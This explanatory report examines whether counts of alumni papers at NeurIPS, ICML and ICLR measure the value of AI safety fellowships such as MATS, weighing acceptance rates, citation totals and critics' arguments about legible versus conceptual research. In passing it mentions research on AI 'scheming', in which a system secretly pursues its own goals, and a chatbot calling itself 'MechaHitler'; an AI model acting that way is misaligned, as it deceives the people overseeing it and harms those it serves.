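# Counting alumni papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR as a measure of AI safety training programs

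## What AI safety programs count and the figures they report

AI safety training programs prepare people for research on reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Most are fellowships lasting a few months, and several publish counts of their alumni's papers as evidence that the training works. These figures measure different things. Some programs report acceptances at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three main academic conferences on machine learning, while others report the total number of papers their alumni have published or the number of citations to those papers.

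### How a mentored fellowship works

MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, has run an AI safety fellowship since late 2021. It matches each fellow (a "scholar" in its older documents) with a mentor, an established researcher who often works at a company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind or a nonprofit such as Redwood Research. The main program usually lasts 12 weeks, in Berkeley or London. MATS told applicants in January 2026 that most fellows settle on an independent project with their mentor in the early weeks, write a research plan, and present a poster at a closing symposium. A MATS research manager checks in with each fellow and can help with stalled experiments, career decisions or a conference submission.

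About three quarters of fellows then go on to the extension phase, which is 6 to 12 months of funded research. The extension accounts for roughly 60% of the total time fellows spend in MATS, and much of the publishable output seems to come from it. In a retrospective on the April to July 2024 extension, MATS noted that many fellows saw the extension as often the only place where they produced legible work, which outsiders can judge by familiar standards. Ten weeks had been enough to build momentum, but fellows were still far from publishable results.

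For the 12 weeks, MATS offers a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing, plus housing, food and travel. The extension pays a stipend of $7,680 a month, or about $92,000 for a full year, before any other costs. Funders want to know what that money buys. They ultimately care about lowering the risk from AI, which they can't observe within the life of a grant, but they can count papers in that time. Applicants also have a reason to look at the count, because more than 60% of fellows at the end of the Winter 2023-24 program named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field, making it the most commonly named obstacle.

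### Conferences, workshops, preprints and posts

Machine learning research is published mainly at conferences, whereas most sciences rely on journals. Authors submit a full paper by a deadline, volunteer reviewers assess it, and the authors can reply. An area chair then recommends acceptance or rejection. At ICML, area chairs are experienced reviewers with broad knowledge of several subfields, and they oversee the reviewers' work. Accepted papers appear in the conference's central proceedings and are called main-track papers.

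NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR accept roughly one submission in four. ICML (2026) accepted 6,552 of 24,661 main-track submissions, or 26.6%, and ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 of 19,525, or 27.4%. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports that NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions that year, or 24.5%. The rate depends considerably on which submissions are counted. Authors withdrew 5,042 of the ICLR submissions before a decision, and the organizers removed another 779 for breaking the rules. ICLR accepted about 39% of the rest. Submissions are also growing fast. ICLR (2026) nearly doubled its area chairs in a year, from 823 to 1,634, but accepted a smaller share of submissions than in 2025, when the rate was 32%.

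"A paper at NeurIPS" can be a paper in the main track, in the separate tracks for evaluations and datasets or for position papers, or in a workshop. Each track has its own call for papers. Workshops are one-day events on a single theme, held alongside the conference. NeurIPS (2026) chose 102 of them from 454 valid proposals for its December 2026 meeting. The conference vets the proposals, but each workshop's organizers handle the call for papers, and they usually review more lightly and welcome short or unfinished work. Many workshops also let authors submit the same work to a main track afterwards. A workshop paper is therefore presented at NeurIPS without having passed the main track's review.

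An institution can easily report main-conference and workshop papers separately. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2026) announced 110 papers at NeurIPS 2026, with 94 in the main conference and 16 in workshops.

Two other forms of publication, preprints and forum posts, don't need anyone's approval. A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly, usually on arXiv, before peer review or without it. A forum post is an essay or a write-up of results on a site such as LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where readers comment and vote. One project can become a post, then a preprint, a workshop paper and a main-track paper, and whoever keeps the tally has to decide whether to count it as one publication or four.

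Authors can also split one project into several papers. ICML program chairs Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues complain in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* of "thinly sliced contributions", meaning large numbers of papers with small variations on one theme, and they think generative AI has made the problem worse. ICLR 2027 is capping submissions at 20 per author, and at one for "new authors", roughly those with no earlier paper at the relevant venues. Many fellows are presumably new authors, in which case the cap will limit how many papers they can submit to ICLR, whatever the quality of their research.

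### MATS's running totals

MATS updates its totals with nearly every call for applications. It reported 446 fellows and 150+ papers in the call for Summer 2026, which opened in December 2025, and slightly higher figures in a reminder a month later. The figures rose again in the call for Autumn 2026 and again in the call for Winter 2027. The last h-index in the table comes from the application page, where MATS listed it in late November 2026 with the same publication and citation totals. Those totals were unchanged in early December, shortly before the Summer 2027 round was due to open.

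| Occasion | Date | People | Publications | Citations | h-index | Publications per person | Citations per publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Summer 2026 | December 2025 | 446 | 150+ | 7,400+ | 37 | 0.34 | 49 |
| Reminder to applicants | January 2026 | 500+ | 160+ | 7,800+ | 40 | 0.32 | 49 |
| Call for Autumn 2026 | closed June 7, 2026 | 527 | 200+ | 12,300+ | – | 0.38 | 62 |
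| Call for Winter 2027 | closed September 6, 2026 | 631 | 215+ | 17,000+ | 59 | 0.34 | 79 |

The last two columns are approximate because they come from dividing rounded numbers. Between the first call and the last, the number of people grew by 41%, publications by 43% and citations by 130%. Publications per person therefore stayed about the same.

This may mean that the papers got better, but a total of this kind would climb steeply even if they did not. Suppose a program publishes 40 papers every year, and each paper collects 10 citations in every year after the one in which it appears. After four years the program has 160 papers and 2,400 citations. After five it has 200 papers and 4,000 citations. The number of papers has risen by a quarter and citations by two thirds, although the quality of the papers and the program's yearly output have not changed. The citation total grows roughly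 with the square of time because old papers keep collecting citations while new ones are added, and it would still rise if the program closed.

Citations are also concentrated in a few papers, so one highly cited paper can raise the average a lot. MATS's page for its Summer 2024 cohort lists related research, most of it dated December 2025, with a citation count for each item. The first fourteen papers have between 0 and 69 citations each, and three of them account for 170 of the 264 citations.

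The organizational h-index is meant to resist that. It is the largest number *h* such that *h* of an organization's papers have at least *h* citations each. An h-index of 59 means that 59 of the 215 or so publications have at least 59 citations each. Those 59 papers must together have at least 59 × 59 = 3,481 citations, about a fifth of the total MATS reports, but the index doesn't show how the rest are distributed. A paper with 5,000 citations adds no more to the index than a paper with 59. Like the citation total, though, the index rises as papers age, and it almost never falls.

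Fellows share papers and some have several, so 0.34 publications per person does not mean that a third of fellows have published. Two fellows, Sara Price and Arjun Panickssery, each appear on two of those fourteen papers. Fellows' involvement also varies. RE-Bench, a test of how well AI agents do machine learning research, is on the same list and has 23 authors, one of whom is a fellow. The word "co-authored", which MATS used in its Summer 2026 call, is accurate, but it covers everything from leading a project to joining a large team.

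MATS does not name any conference in these headline figures. It used the word "papers" up to January 2026 and "publications" from the Autumn 2026 call onwards, without defining either term. Readers cannot tell from the totals how many of the 215 went through peer review or how many are main-track papers.

### Where conferences come in

MATS's more detailed reports do mention conferences. After the Winter 2023-24 program, MATS published mentors' judgments of which outcomes each fellow could likely achieve within a year if the fellow wanted to. Of the 56 fellows with an evaluation, mentors thought 43 (77%) could produce a first-author paper at a top conference, 23 could get a job offer from an AI lab's safety team, and 9 could found a new research organization. These are forecasts of ability by mentors who had picked the fellows and were working with them, and conference reviewers played no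 part in them.

The 2024 retrospective followed 36 members of the same cohort through the extension and reports actual results alongside the forecasts. About 75% published their research in some form, which for MATS includes forum posts and code as well as papers. The retrospective gives two inconsistent figures for conference papers. In the summary, 57% of those who published had work accepted to a conference, which is about 43% of the cohort, or 15 people. Later in the text, 57% of the total cohort published a peer-reviewed paper, which would be 20 or 21 people. The follow-up survey had only 18 respondents, and MATS warns that they may not represent the rest.

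Under either version, "a conference" may include workshops. MATS lists the submission dates for NeurIPS and for an ICML workshop on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, among the deadlines that shaped fellows' plans that spring. Its page on the Summer 2024 cohort is more exact, mentioning a paper on manipulation by language models that was accepted to NeurIPS workshops and fellows' contributions to a paper on AI debate that won a best paper award at ICML 2024.

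### What other programs report

Longterm Wiki's online reference guide *AI Safety Training Programs* omits the word "workshop" in two of its three descriptions of papers from LASR Labs, a 13-week program in London. According to the section on LASR, all five papers from the Summer 2024 cohort went to NeurIPS workshops. The comparison table lists them as "at NeurIPS", and the opening summary lists them as "5 NeurIPS papers". Anyone who reads only the summary will probably assume that all five were main-track papers. The guide also mentions research accepted at ICML and NeurIPS from SPAR, a part-time remote program that offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, but doesn't give the number of papers or the track.

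Anthropic reports that over 65% of the more than 200 fellows in its four-month fellowship have published work from the program, but it names no conference. A share of fellows is easier to interpret than a running total because it does not grow merely when the program admits more people, although it can still rise as past fellows finish their papers. "Published work" is a broad category, and Anthropic's examples include an openly released method for tracing a model's internal steps. Longterm Wiki gives a higher figure, over 80%, for the first cohort alone, which may be because later fellows have had less time to finish.

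ERA, a fellowship whose alumni work in both technical research and AI governance, does not report a paper count. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* consists of testimonials and a list of former fellows and their employers, including the UK AI Security Institute, the RAND Corporation and Apollo Research.

Alongside papers, programs most often report jobs. Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to join the company full-time. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI safety or security and 10% have co-founded active AI safety startups, and it credits alumni with founding more than 30 initiatives. It also tracks careers through surveys, including one of its alumni in 2024. In the Autumn 2026 call, MATS gave a figure of 80% for alumni who had finished before 2025. The 75% figure includes an extra year of alumni, who have had less time to find a job. In the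 follow-up to the 2024 extension, 61% of the 18 fellows who replied were working full-time on AI safety about five months after the program, and 17% (three fellows) had no job.

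## The case for conference papers as outside review and a link to mainstream machine learning

Most of the other evidence that programs offer comes from people inside AI safety. Mentors choose the fellows and later judge what they could achieve, and some of the organizations that supply mentors also hire alumni. Anthropic, for example, hires over a third of its own fellows. Supporters of counting conference papers like the measure mainly because submissions go to reviewers who had no part in choosing the fellow and gain nothing if the program looks good.

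Outside review matters in a field this small, because approval from insiders is weak evidence when they share the assumptions that a paper ought to test. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article from late 2025, describes a community whose researchers and funders often live and work in the same few buildings. Training programs such as MATS are funded by a tight circle of donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. (The largest donor it discusses, Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.) The article quotes a group of researchers who worry about studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. Most of these studies come from a small, overlapping set of authors who have already argued that very powerful AI may arrive soon. The critics take the risk of scheming seriously, but they see a danger of groupthink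 and compare the situation to research on ape language 50 years ago.

Daniel Paleka, who collects and comments on safety papers, argues that without rigor and metrics, a fast-growing field rewards people for announcing new research directions, inventing terminology and winning the approval of alignment insiders.

### What writing for reviewers adds

Supporters also value the writing and review that come before a conference's decision. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, argues that peer-reviewed papers force researchers to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems and give them the feedback they need. It adds that very good researchers may be staying away because the field's problems are vague.

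Reviewers also expect authors to know what others have already done. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, told Transformer that newcomers to AI safety often don't. They said trainees in mechanistic interpretability, which looks inside models to explain their behavior, don't engage much with mainstream academic venues and so tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. The article doesn't count the reinvented methods, so it's hard to say how common the problem is. The complaint also doesn't show that academia does better work. In the discussion under *The role of academia in AI Safety*, one commenter said that much of the progress in mechanistic interpretability came from Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic. The essay's author replied that SHAP and LIME, two methods for explaining a model's predictions, came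 out of universities. Both are right, and a newcomer who reads only academic work or only work from AI companies will miss a good deal.

Conference papers can also reach readers who never look at alignment forums. One academic who had shown forum posts to people in machine learning reported that they typically reacted in one of two ways. Some had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that, while others couldn't judge the work because nothing tied it to code or mathematics. A conference paper overcomes the first reaction, and a good one also overcomes the second by making that connection.

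Employers can use the same signal. The fellows who named their publication record as an obstacle to a career presumably had this in mind. An accepted paper helps its author get hired even if hardly anyone reads it, so a paper count partly measures something useful to alumni, whether or not it also measures progress on AI safety.

### Krueger's argument and the replies

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, made the case for papers directly to the field in a 2023 LessWrong post. He had been urging safety researchers outside universities to publish in machine learning venues, and he retold those conversations as a short, stylized dialogue. Transformer quotes the three reasons the researchers gave for not publishing, as paraphrased by Krueger: "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me", "We don't know how to write ML papers", and "We are all too busy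 with other things and nobody wants to."

Krueger answered each of their objections. He said that researchers they had never met might have valuable expertise, and that progress in AI was making the wider machine learning community take the risks more seriously. People who can't write machine learning papers could learn, or hire someone who can. He saw being too busy as a problem of incentives, and concluded that funding should depend on producing legible work. A program that reports its conference papers to funders comes close to what he proposed, even if no funder makes this a condition of a grant.

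Krueger also offered what he called a cynical thought, that researchers who don't publish make themselves gatekeepers, because anyone interested in the topic has to talk to them and nobody with more experience shows that the work is wrong or obsolete. Several commenters found this unfair. They said that anyone can read a forum post for free, and that the tedium of academic formatting is enough to explain why researchers don't publish. Krueger replied that he was describing the effect of not publishing and was not accusing anyone of bad motives.

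The most substantial exchange was between Steven Byrnes and David Manheim. Byrnes, a physicist by training, works on AI safety, focusing on the brain's algorithms. He replied that conference papers take time away from research, that this may or may not be worthwhile for a given person, and that he saw no obvious reason for funders to push everyone in the same direction. Manheim, who writes for both peer-reviewed outlets and forums, thought this was the wrong calculation because publication is a public good. Most of the benefit goes to people other than the author, so authors who consider only what they themselves gain or lose will publish too little.

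Suppose, for example, that a paper takes its author 100 hours, saves the author 20 hours of explaining the work later, and saves 50 other researchers 5 hours each. The author loses 80 hours overall, but the field as a whole, including the author, saves 170.

Byrnes agreed that the benefit to the field was what counted, but he argued that people already put too much effort into legible signs of progress and too little into progress itself, because those signs bring grants, jobs and status. He distinguished between figuring things out, explaining them to other safety researchers, and explaining them to the machine learning community, and he leaned towards thinking that the field already did slightly too much of the last. Academics who care about AI risk, such as those at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, do it all the time. He thought that aiming at a conference would halve the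 amount of research some people got done, and that the loss would be larger if it also changed what they chose to work on.

The two arguments seem to fit different people. Manheim's worry applies to an independent researcher whose donors read the forums, because that researcher gains little from a conference paper. A fellow who will be looking for a job in six months gains a lot from one and needs no extra incentive from a program that counts papers. Most participants in training programs are closer to the fellow's situation.

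Byrnes and Manheim came close to agreeing on some points. Byrnes said that a post in plain language could reach machine learning researchers about as well as a paper and in far less time, and that a preprint looks like a paper and can be cited like one, without the wait for review. Manheim endorsed starting with preprints, though he said the author gets less feedback that way. Preprints can still take a lot of work, and the two he had helped make from forum arguments both needed heavy rewriting. He also agreed that people chase signs of progress too much.

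Manheim's remaining objection was that researchers can easily believe they are making progress when reviewers would quickly find that the work is incomplete or repeats something the author had never read. Byrnes did not answer this. Manheim had no figure to counter Byrnes's estimate of the lost research time, and conceded that he might be underestimating the burden on people who have never written a paper.

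Krueger said his advice applied to any academic community, including neuroscience. Byrnes answered that he already reached neuroscientists by writing posts for them and emailing them for comments, and that far more of them knew his ideas than if he had spent the same time on journal papers. He was told that he was unusually proactive and had a PhD, and that early-career people without one find it hard to be taken seriously until they have a legible record. This argument about careers is probably the best one in the discussion for fellows in particular.

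The agreement on preprints narrows the case for counting acceptances. A preprint already has a paper's format, and other researchers can find and cite it. Acceptance adds the reviewers' comments and their verdict, which depends partly on luck. Colin Raffel observes in *Throwback Thursday* that because of this luck, people benefit from resubmitting middling papers until one gets in.

### Is review too slow?

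Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety research nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years anywhere else. Adam Gleave, founder of the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, said that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it opens. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to spend on writing.

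Hobbhahn and Gleave object to conferences as a way to spread new research. Authors can post a preprint on the day they submit, so readers don't have to wait for the reviewers. The reviewers' decision comes later, but a funder looking back over several years of a program can wait three months for it. Gleave was also talking about big papers. A fellow's first paper rarely spreads the way those do, and a conference might bring it some extra readers, though perhaps not many, since it would compete with thousands of other accepted papers.

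Hilton's point is harder to answer. If the next two years are decisive, the time spent writing is a serious loss even if reviewers work quickly.

### What an acceptance shows about ties to mainstream machine learning

People who say that conference papers connect AI safety with mainstream machine learning may mean that safety researchers meet the wider field's standards, that others in the field cite them, that the two groups write papers together, or that safety researchers are persuading their colleagues about the risks of AI. An acceptance is direct evidence only that the paper met the field's standards, because reviewers judged it sound and new enough to publish.

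Acceptance at a conference is little evidence of who cites the paper afterwards. Other safety researchers could account for nearly all the citations to a safety paper at NeurIPS. MATS's total of more than 17,000 citations doesn't separate citations by safety researchers from citations by others. Anyone with the list of citing papers could separate them, at least roughly, by checking whether their authors had published on AI safety before.

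There is better evidence on co-authorship, but it concerns a different divide, the one between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as biased or unaccountable systems. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They used a list of keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. Papers that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the remaining 609 as mixed. They classified authors the same way from their combined papers and linked co-authors in a network, leaving out authors with a single paper.

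In that network, 83.1% of collaborations were between two people from the same group. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to group, about half of all collaborations would have been within a group, so the separation is large. The groups were also separated across longer chains of co-authors. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other, compared with the 21.5% that Roytburg and Miller would expect if the labels were assigned at random.

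Two details make the divide look less stark. First, 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network (51%) had a mixed record. The three percentages above are arithmetically consistent with a calculation that has only two groups, which suggests that Roytburg and Miller either set the mixed authors aside or assigned each of them to a side. If they set them aside, the 83.1% describes fewer than half of the authors and omits the people who work on both subjects. Second, Roytburg and Miller find that a few people connect the two fields, with the best-connected 1% of authors sitting on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But the figure is still 52.9% when the labels are randomly shuffled, so most of that concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people have a great many co-authors.

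The study's data source may be its most useful feature for the question of alumni papers, because every author in it had published in the proceedings of a major conference. The two groups still wrote mostly among themselves, so researchers can evidently share a venue for years without working together.

The study can't show whether the same is true of safety researchers and the rest of machine learning, because its first stage removed the other 96,000 or so papers. Roytburg and Miller also didn't identify alumni of any program. Many alumni would be missing from the network anyway, since it leaves out preprints and anyone with only one paper in the collection. A program could provide some of the missing evidence by reporting how many of its alumni's papers have a co-author who had never published on AI safety before.

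Persuasion is the hardest of these to observe. A reviewer can accept a paper on a model's internal workings without sharing its author's views on catastrophic risk, or even knowing them, and an author who wants a paper accepted has some reason to leave those views out. Attitudes in universities have changed. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", while the Harvard interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students. Safety papers at the main conferences may have contributed to that change. But AI systems also became far more capable over the same years, which would have drawn students to the subject even without papers by fellows.

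## The case that the measure favours empirical over conceptual and theoretical research

Reviewers can only vouch for work they know how to judge, and some AI safety researchers think that much of the field's most important work is hard to judge. If so, conference papers are a poor guide to how well a program is doing. They argue that reviewers prefer experiments and results they can check, and that a fellowship of about three months suits projects that finish quickly. A program that funders judge by its papers then has a reason to choose mentors, fellows and projects that will yield papers. Research that takes years adds nothing to the total in the meantime, and a fellow who concludes that a popular research agenda won't work may never add anything.

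Hardly any published criticism is about alumni paper counts specifically. Most of it is about what the field as a whole rewards, so applying it to the metric is an inference. The point about time has the best evidence. MATS tells applicants to its theory track that theoretical work typically takes longer than empirical work, and it expects many of them to keep refining their results after the program. Roughly 80% of fellows who applied for an extension in recent cohorts got one, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page. An extension brings the limit closer to a year than to three months, but a year is still short for developing a new theory of agency.

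The claim about reviewers is plausible, but the critics don't test it by comparing acceptance rates for different kinds of alignment paper. It also applies less to theory than to conceptual work, because reviewers can check a proof. The critics infer from programs' incentives that programs respond by choosing different mentors and projects.

### Alice, Bob and the streetlight

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 forum post on the field's incentives, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that most of his colleagues work on easy problems and few work on the ones that could decide whether humanity survives. He compares them to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

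Wentworth's main explanation is selection, which he illustrates with two imaginary graduates who join MATS or a similar program. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when people can't check its answers (for example, because something has tampered with their sensors). She comes to understand why the problem is hard, realizes she is getting nowhere, and moves into technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a judge find the right answer. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on any likely bottleneck, but Bob's output is easy to measure, unlike its effect on humanity's survival.

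Wentworth doesn't discuss conferences, but a count of conference papers would credit Bob's project and not Alice's. Bob can give language models questions with known answers, have them debate, and report how often a judge is right with and without the debate. Reviewers know how to assess a comparison like that, and the debate paper that MATS fellows contributed to won its award at ICML. Alice has an explanation of why she is stuck, and to accept it, reviewers would have to agree that the obstacle is real and that she hasn't missed a way around it.

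A count of zero isn't obviously unfair to Alice, since she hasn't solved anything. The trouble is that over many such cases, people like Bob stay in the field and people like Alice leave, regardless of whose problem matters more. Wentworth concedes that this would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on, so the story alone can't show that the field has gone wrong. He assumes it has and refers readers who disagree to other posts.

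A later reviewer on the forum replied that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is a sensible preference for problems on which people can make progress. Wentworth blames recruitment from student clubs, which he thinks brings in ordinary science and engineering undergraduates when the hard problems need something like the skill of a physics postdoc. The reviewer said he was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. In the Winter 2023-24 cohort, 58% of fellows had a master's degree or PhD or were studying for one. That doesn't fit Wentworth's description very well, though he doesn't regard a machine learning PhD as equivalent to one in physics.

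In 2024, one commenter made a related criticism directly to MATS. The commenter argued that fast, legible work on a topic makes the topic look productive, so more people fund it and work on it, which produces more legible work. The commenter imagined a field with 10,000 researchers in mechanistic interpretability and 10 in agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what an agent is. Nearly all the jobs, money and concrete project ideas would be in interpretability, even if agent foundations deserved far more attention. A program that tried to meet the field's needs would therefore train more interpretability researchers. This is probably the closest anyone has come to criticizing the metric itself, though the commenter complained of "common metrics" without singling out papers.

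### Legible to whom?

Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) gives a different reason to distrust visible progress. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it and are therefore unlikely to deploy an AI system until it is solved. They may well deploy a system with illegible problems, because they don't see those problems. Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to delay deployment, which leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems does little to prevent an existential catastrophe and may make one more likely, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. One example in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* is whether AI systems will be competent at philosophy, which Dai thinks they must be if people are to rely on them for safety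 research.

Dai is writing about executives and officials, not conference reviewers. The argument bears on paper counts only through one remark, that problems illegible to leaders are more likely to be illegible to researchers and funders too, and so to be neglected. Even if that is right, it isn't an objection to every conference paper. An experiment that demonstrates a danger people had dismissed would do what Dai wants and also count as a publication. Dai has more reason to worry about papers that make further progress on dangers everyone already recognizes.

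Commenters questioned whether leaders wait for legible problems to be solved. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". The same commenter suggested that legible problems may tend to be the important ones, in which case Dai's advice would draw scarce researchers away from urgent work. Dai also reports an objection from an earlier debate with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who argued that researchers may have to solve a legible problem, such as aligning current models, before they can tackle a less legible one.

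*An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, written in 2023 when MATS was called SERI MATS, argues that independent alignment researchers need to be unusually good at philosophy of science, because the field has no settled paradigm for judging which questions and methods are sound. The letter asks for seminars on this because university students absorb it from their advisors over several years, while MATS fellows have only months. The previous cohort's curriculum included a debate on how much to invest in interpretability and a seminar on technical writing, but almost nothing else on research methods or strategy.

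The letter's author complains that much alignment work on LessWrong builds long chains of reasoning on intuition and resembles philosophy more than science, so the letter isn't a defense of conceptual research in general. It doesn't mention publications either, but it is relevant to paper counts because a fellow could become much better at judging research agendas without producing a paper.

One commenter replied that software engineering lets people run experiments quickly, which makes it harder to be wrong. Ryan Kidd of MATS answered that the program already aimed to develop originality as well as breadth and depth of knowledge, and had run several workshops on research strategy the previous winter. The letter's author accepted that MATS was doing most of what the letter asked for, though outsiders hadn't been able to see it.

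### Reasons to favor empirical work

If most of the useful work is empirical, a measure that favors it may do little harm. In a 2022 discussion, Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk of an AI takeover, said she expected the vast majority of the technical work needed to reduce that risk to be empirical, whether measured by hours or by credit for the result. She was skeptical of most theoretical alignment research she had seen. Her main exception was the Alignment Research Center, which she disclosed her husband had founded. She credited early theorists with bringing the problem to people's attention, but was much less excited by later attempts to solve it by theory. Another participant disagreed strongly, saying that empirical alignment work over the previous five years had mostly made AI systems more capable.

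Cotra's view supports empirical research more than it supports counting papers. She thought there was much less good empirical work than there could be, partly because many researchers understood the problem differently than she did and worked on difficulties she considered less central. A paper on one of those difficulties adds as much to a program's total as a paper on one she considered central.

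The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why conceptual work would be at a disadvantage under other measures too. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, part of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he observes that scientists can check most research against experiments or formal proofs, but can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it. He counts philosophy, futurism and some alignment research as conceptual, including work on how an AI system might become dangerous and criticism of plans that nobody can test yet. People have a fairly weak record of evaluating such work, and they disagree about it for much longer than they do about empirical science.

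Carlsmith is mainly concerned with research by AI systems, but conceptual work is just as hard to judge when the researcher is a fellow. If he is right, a program can't remove the bias by replacing conference papers with another measure. Mentors' ratings and funders' own reading also depend on somebody judging the work, and good judges of conceptual work will often disagree. This difficulty is no reason to stop doing conceptual research, which Carlsmith expects the path to safe superintelligence to require. He is cautiously optimistic, however, that people can build AI systems that match the best human alignment researchers without first making major conceptual advances that they can't test.

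Conceptual work sometimes becomes testable later. One of Carlsmith's examples of conceptual research is the original 2018 proposal for AI safety via debate. Bob's kind of experiment and the paper that won an award in 2024 both depend on that proposal. Counting conference papers gives credit to the people who ran the test, and although citations may eventually give credit to the people who had the idea, a program might wait years to see them. *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations* also argues for patience, on the grounds that many great scientists laid the groundwork for their later theories without clear feedback or an obvious path to impact. It warns that demanding these too early can push researchers towards narrow, concrete problems that turn out not to matter.

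### What MATS supports

MATS has entered several areas that rarely produce conference papers, which it would have little reason to do if paper counts determined its choices. In its Autumn 2026 round, it added tracks for biosecurity and for people founding organizations. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists 62 named streams for Winter 2027, each led by one or more mentors with a shared agenda, and 19 of them appear under more than one track.

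| Track | Streams | Also listed under Empirical |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 37 | – |
| Policy and Governance | 12 | 0 |
| Biosecurity | 9 | 7 |
| Strategy and Forecasting | 7 | 0 |
| Founding and Field-Building | 7 | 1 |
| Theory | 6 | 4 |
| Systems Security | 4 | 1 |

The streams lean strongly towards experiments. About 60% are at least partly empirical, and only two, those of Richard Ngo and the Alignment Research Center, appear under Theory alone. Streams take different numbers of fellows, so these figures don't give the shares of the cohort. Another 23 streams are in neither the empirical nor the theory track. Most of these are in governance, strategy or founding organizations, where a NeurIPS paper is unlikely, so the program is probably not choosing streams only to raise its paper total.

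The theory track is for what MATS calls "durable conceptual progress". Fellows must still finish with something concrete, but a conceptual write-up is as acceptable as a paper. Some streams suit conferences much better than others. Ngo wants a better account of how intelligent agents model, threaten and merge with one another, and the only qualification he requires is clear and curious thinking. Shafi Goldwasser and Orr Paradise study when AI systems can prove that their outputs are correct, and papers in their stream often combine a theorem with an experiment. A program could therefore expand its theory track and raise its count of conference papers by adding more streams like theirs, without supporting any more work like Ngo's.

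Mentors matter more than track names, because they choose the fellows and often shape the projects. For Winter 2024-25, 87 prospective mentors applied to MATS and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to take only 80. Twelve advisors from nonprofits, AI companies, think tanks and grantmakers rated the applicants, mostly in their own areas of research. MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10. It also took some who scored between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly to offset any biases among the advisors. People working on evaluations, oversight and control did relatively well in this process, and interpretability researchers relatively poorly.

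The published criteria don't mention paper counts, although advisors may have considered publication records in their ratings. One commenter objected that outsiders could learn very little from summary statistics about the advisors, and asked MATS to name the advisors or be more specific about its criteria.

Kidd defends the mix as a portfolio. MATS's retrospective on Winter 2023-24, which he co-wrote, says MATS aimed for a "diverse portfolio of research bets" that could succeed even if some agendas failed. MATS also acknowledged there that backing too many mentors with one style of research could shift the direction of the whole field, since it then had about 60 fellows in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers. Interpretability accounted for 44% of that cohort's research, and MATS planned to cut this to 35% the following summer. When a policy researcher urged MATS to do more on governance,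 Kidd said the main constraint was a shortage of mentors. MATS had approached 25 people working on governance, policy or national security and had received seven further expressions of interest.

The host of The Cognitive Revolution podcast drew a similar conclusion after interviewing Kidd in January 2026. He says in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that experts disagree so much that a portfolio of research bets is the only position he can confidently defend. That is a good reason to support several kinds of research, but it doesn't determine how much to support each. Someone who shares Wentworth's view will think two purely theoretical streams out of 62 are far too few, while someone who shares Cotra's may think they are enough.

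In August 2026, MATS also announced a program for slower work, the MATS Residency, which supports up to 30 researchers a year for 6 to 24 months. It puts the quality and seriousness of applicants' work ahead of formal publications, and encourages people whose best work is confidential or unpublished to apply. This partly answers the complaint about time, but only for experienced researchers, so a newcomer like Alice would not qualify. The announcement still gives MATS's paper and citation totals in its opening lines.

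### What employers want

Employers' preferences are another reason for a program to favor experiments. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, published in May 2024, MATS interviewed people at AI safety organizations and sorted researchers into types. "Iterators" run experiments well within an existing agenda, while "Connectors" are strong conceptual thinkers who can link theory to experiment. The large AI companies wanted experienced Iterators to clear their backlogs of experiments, and smaller organizations wanted Iterators too. Connectors were also harder to train, because they needed long periods of study and debate.

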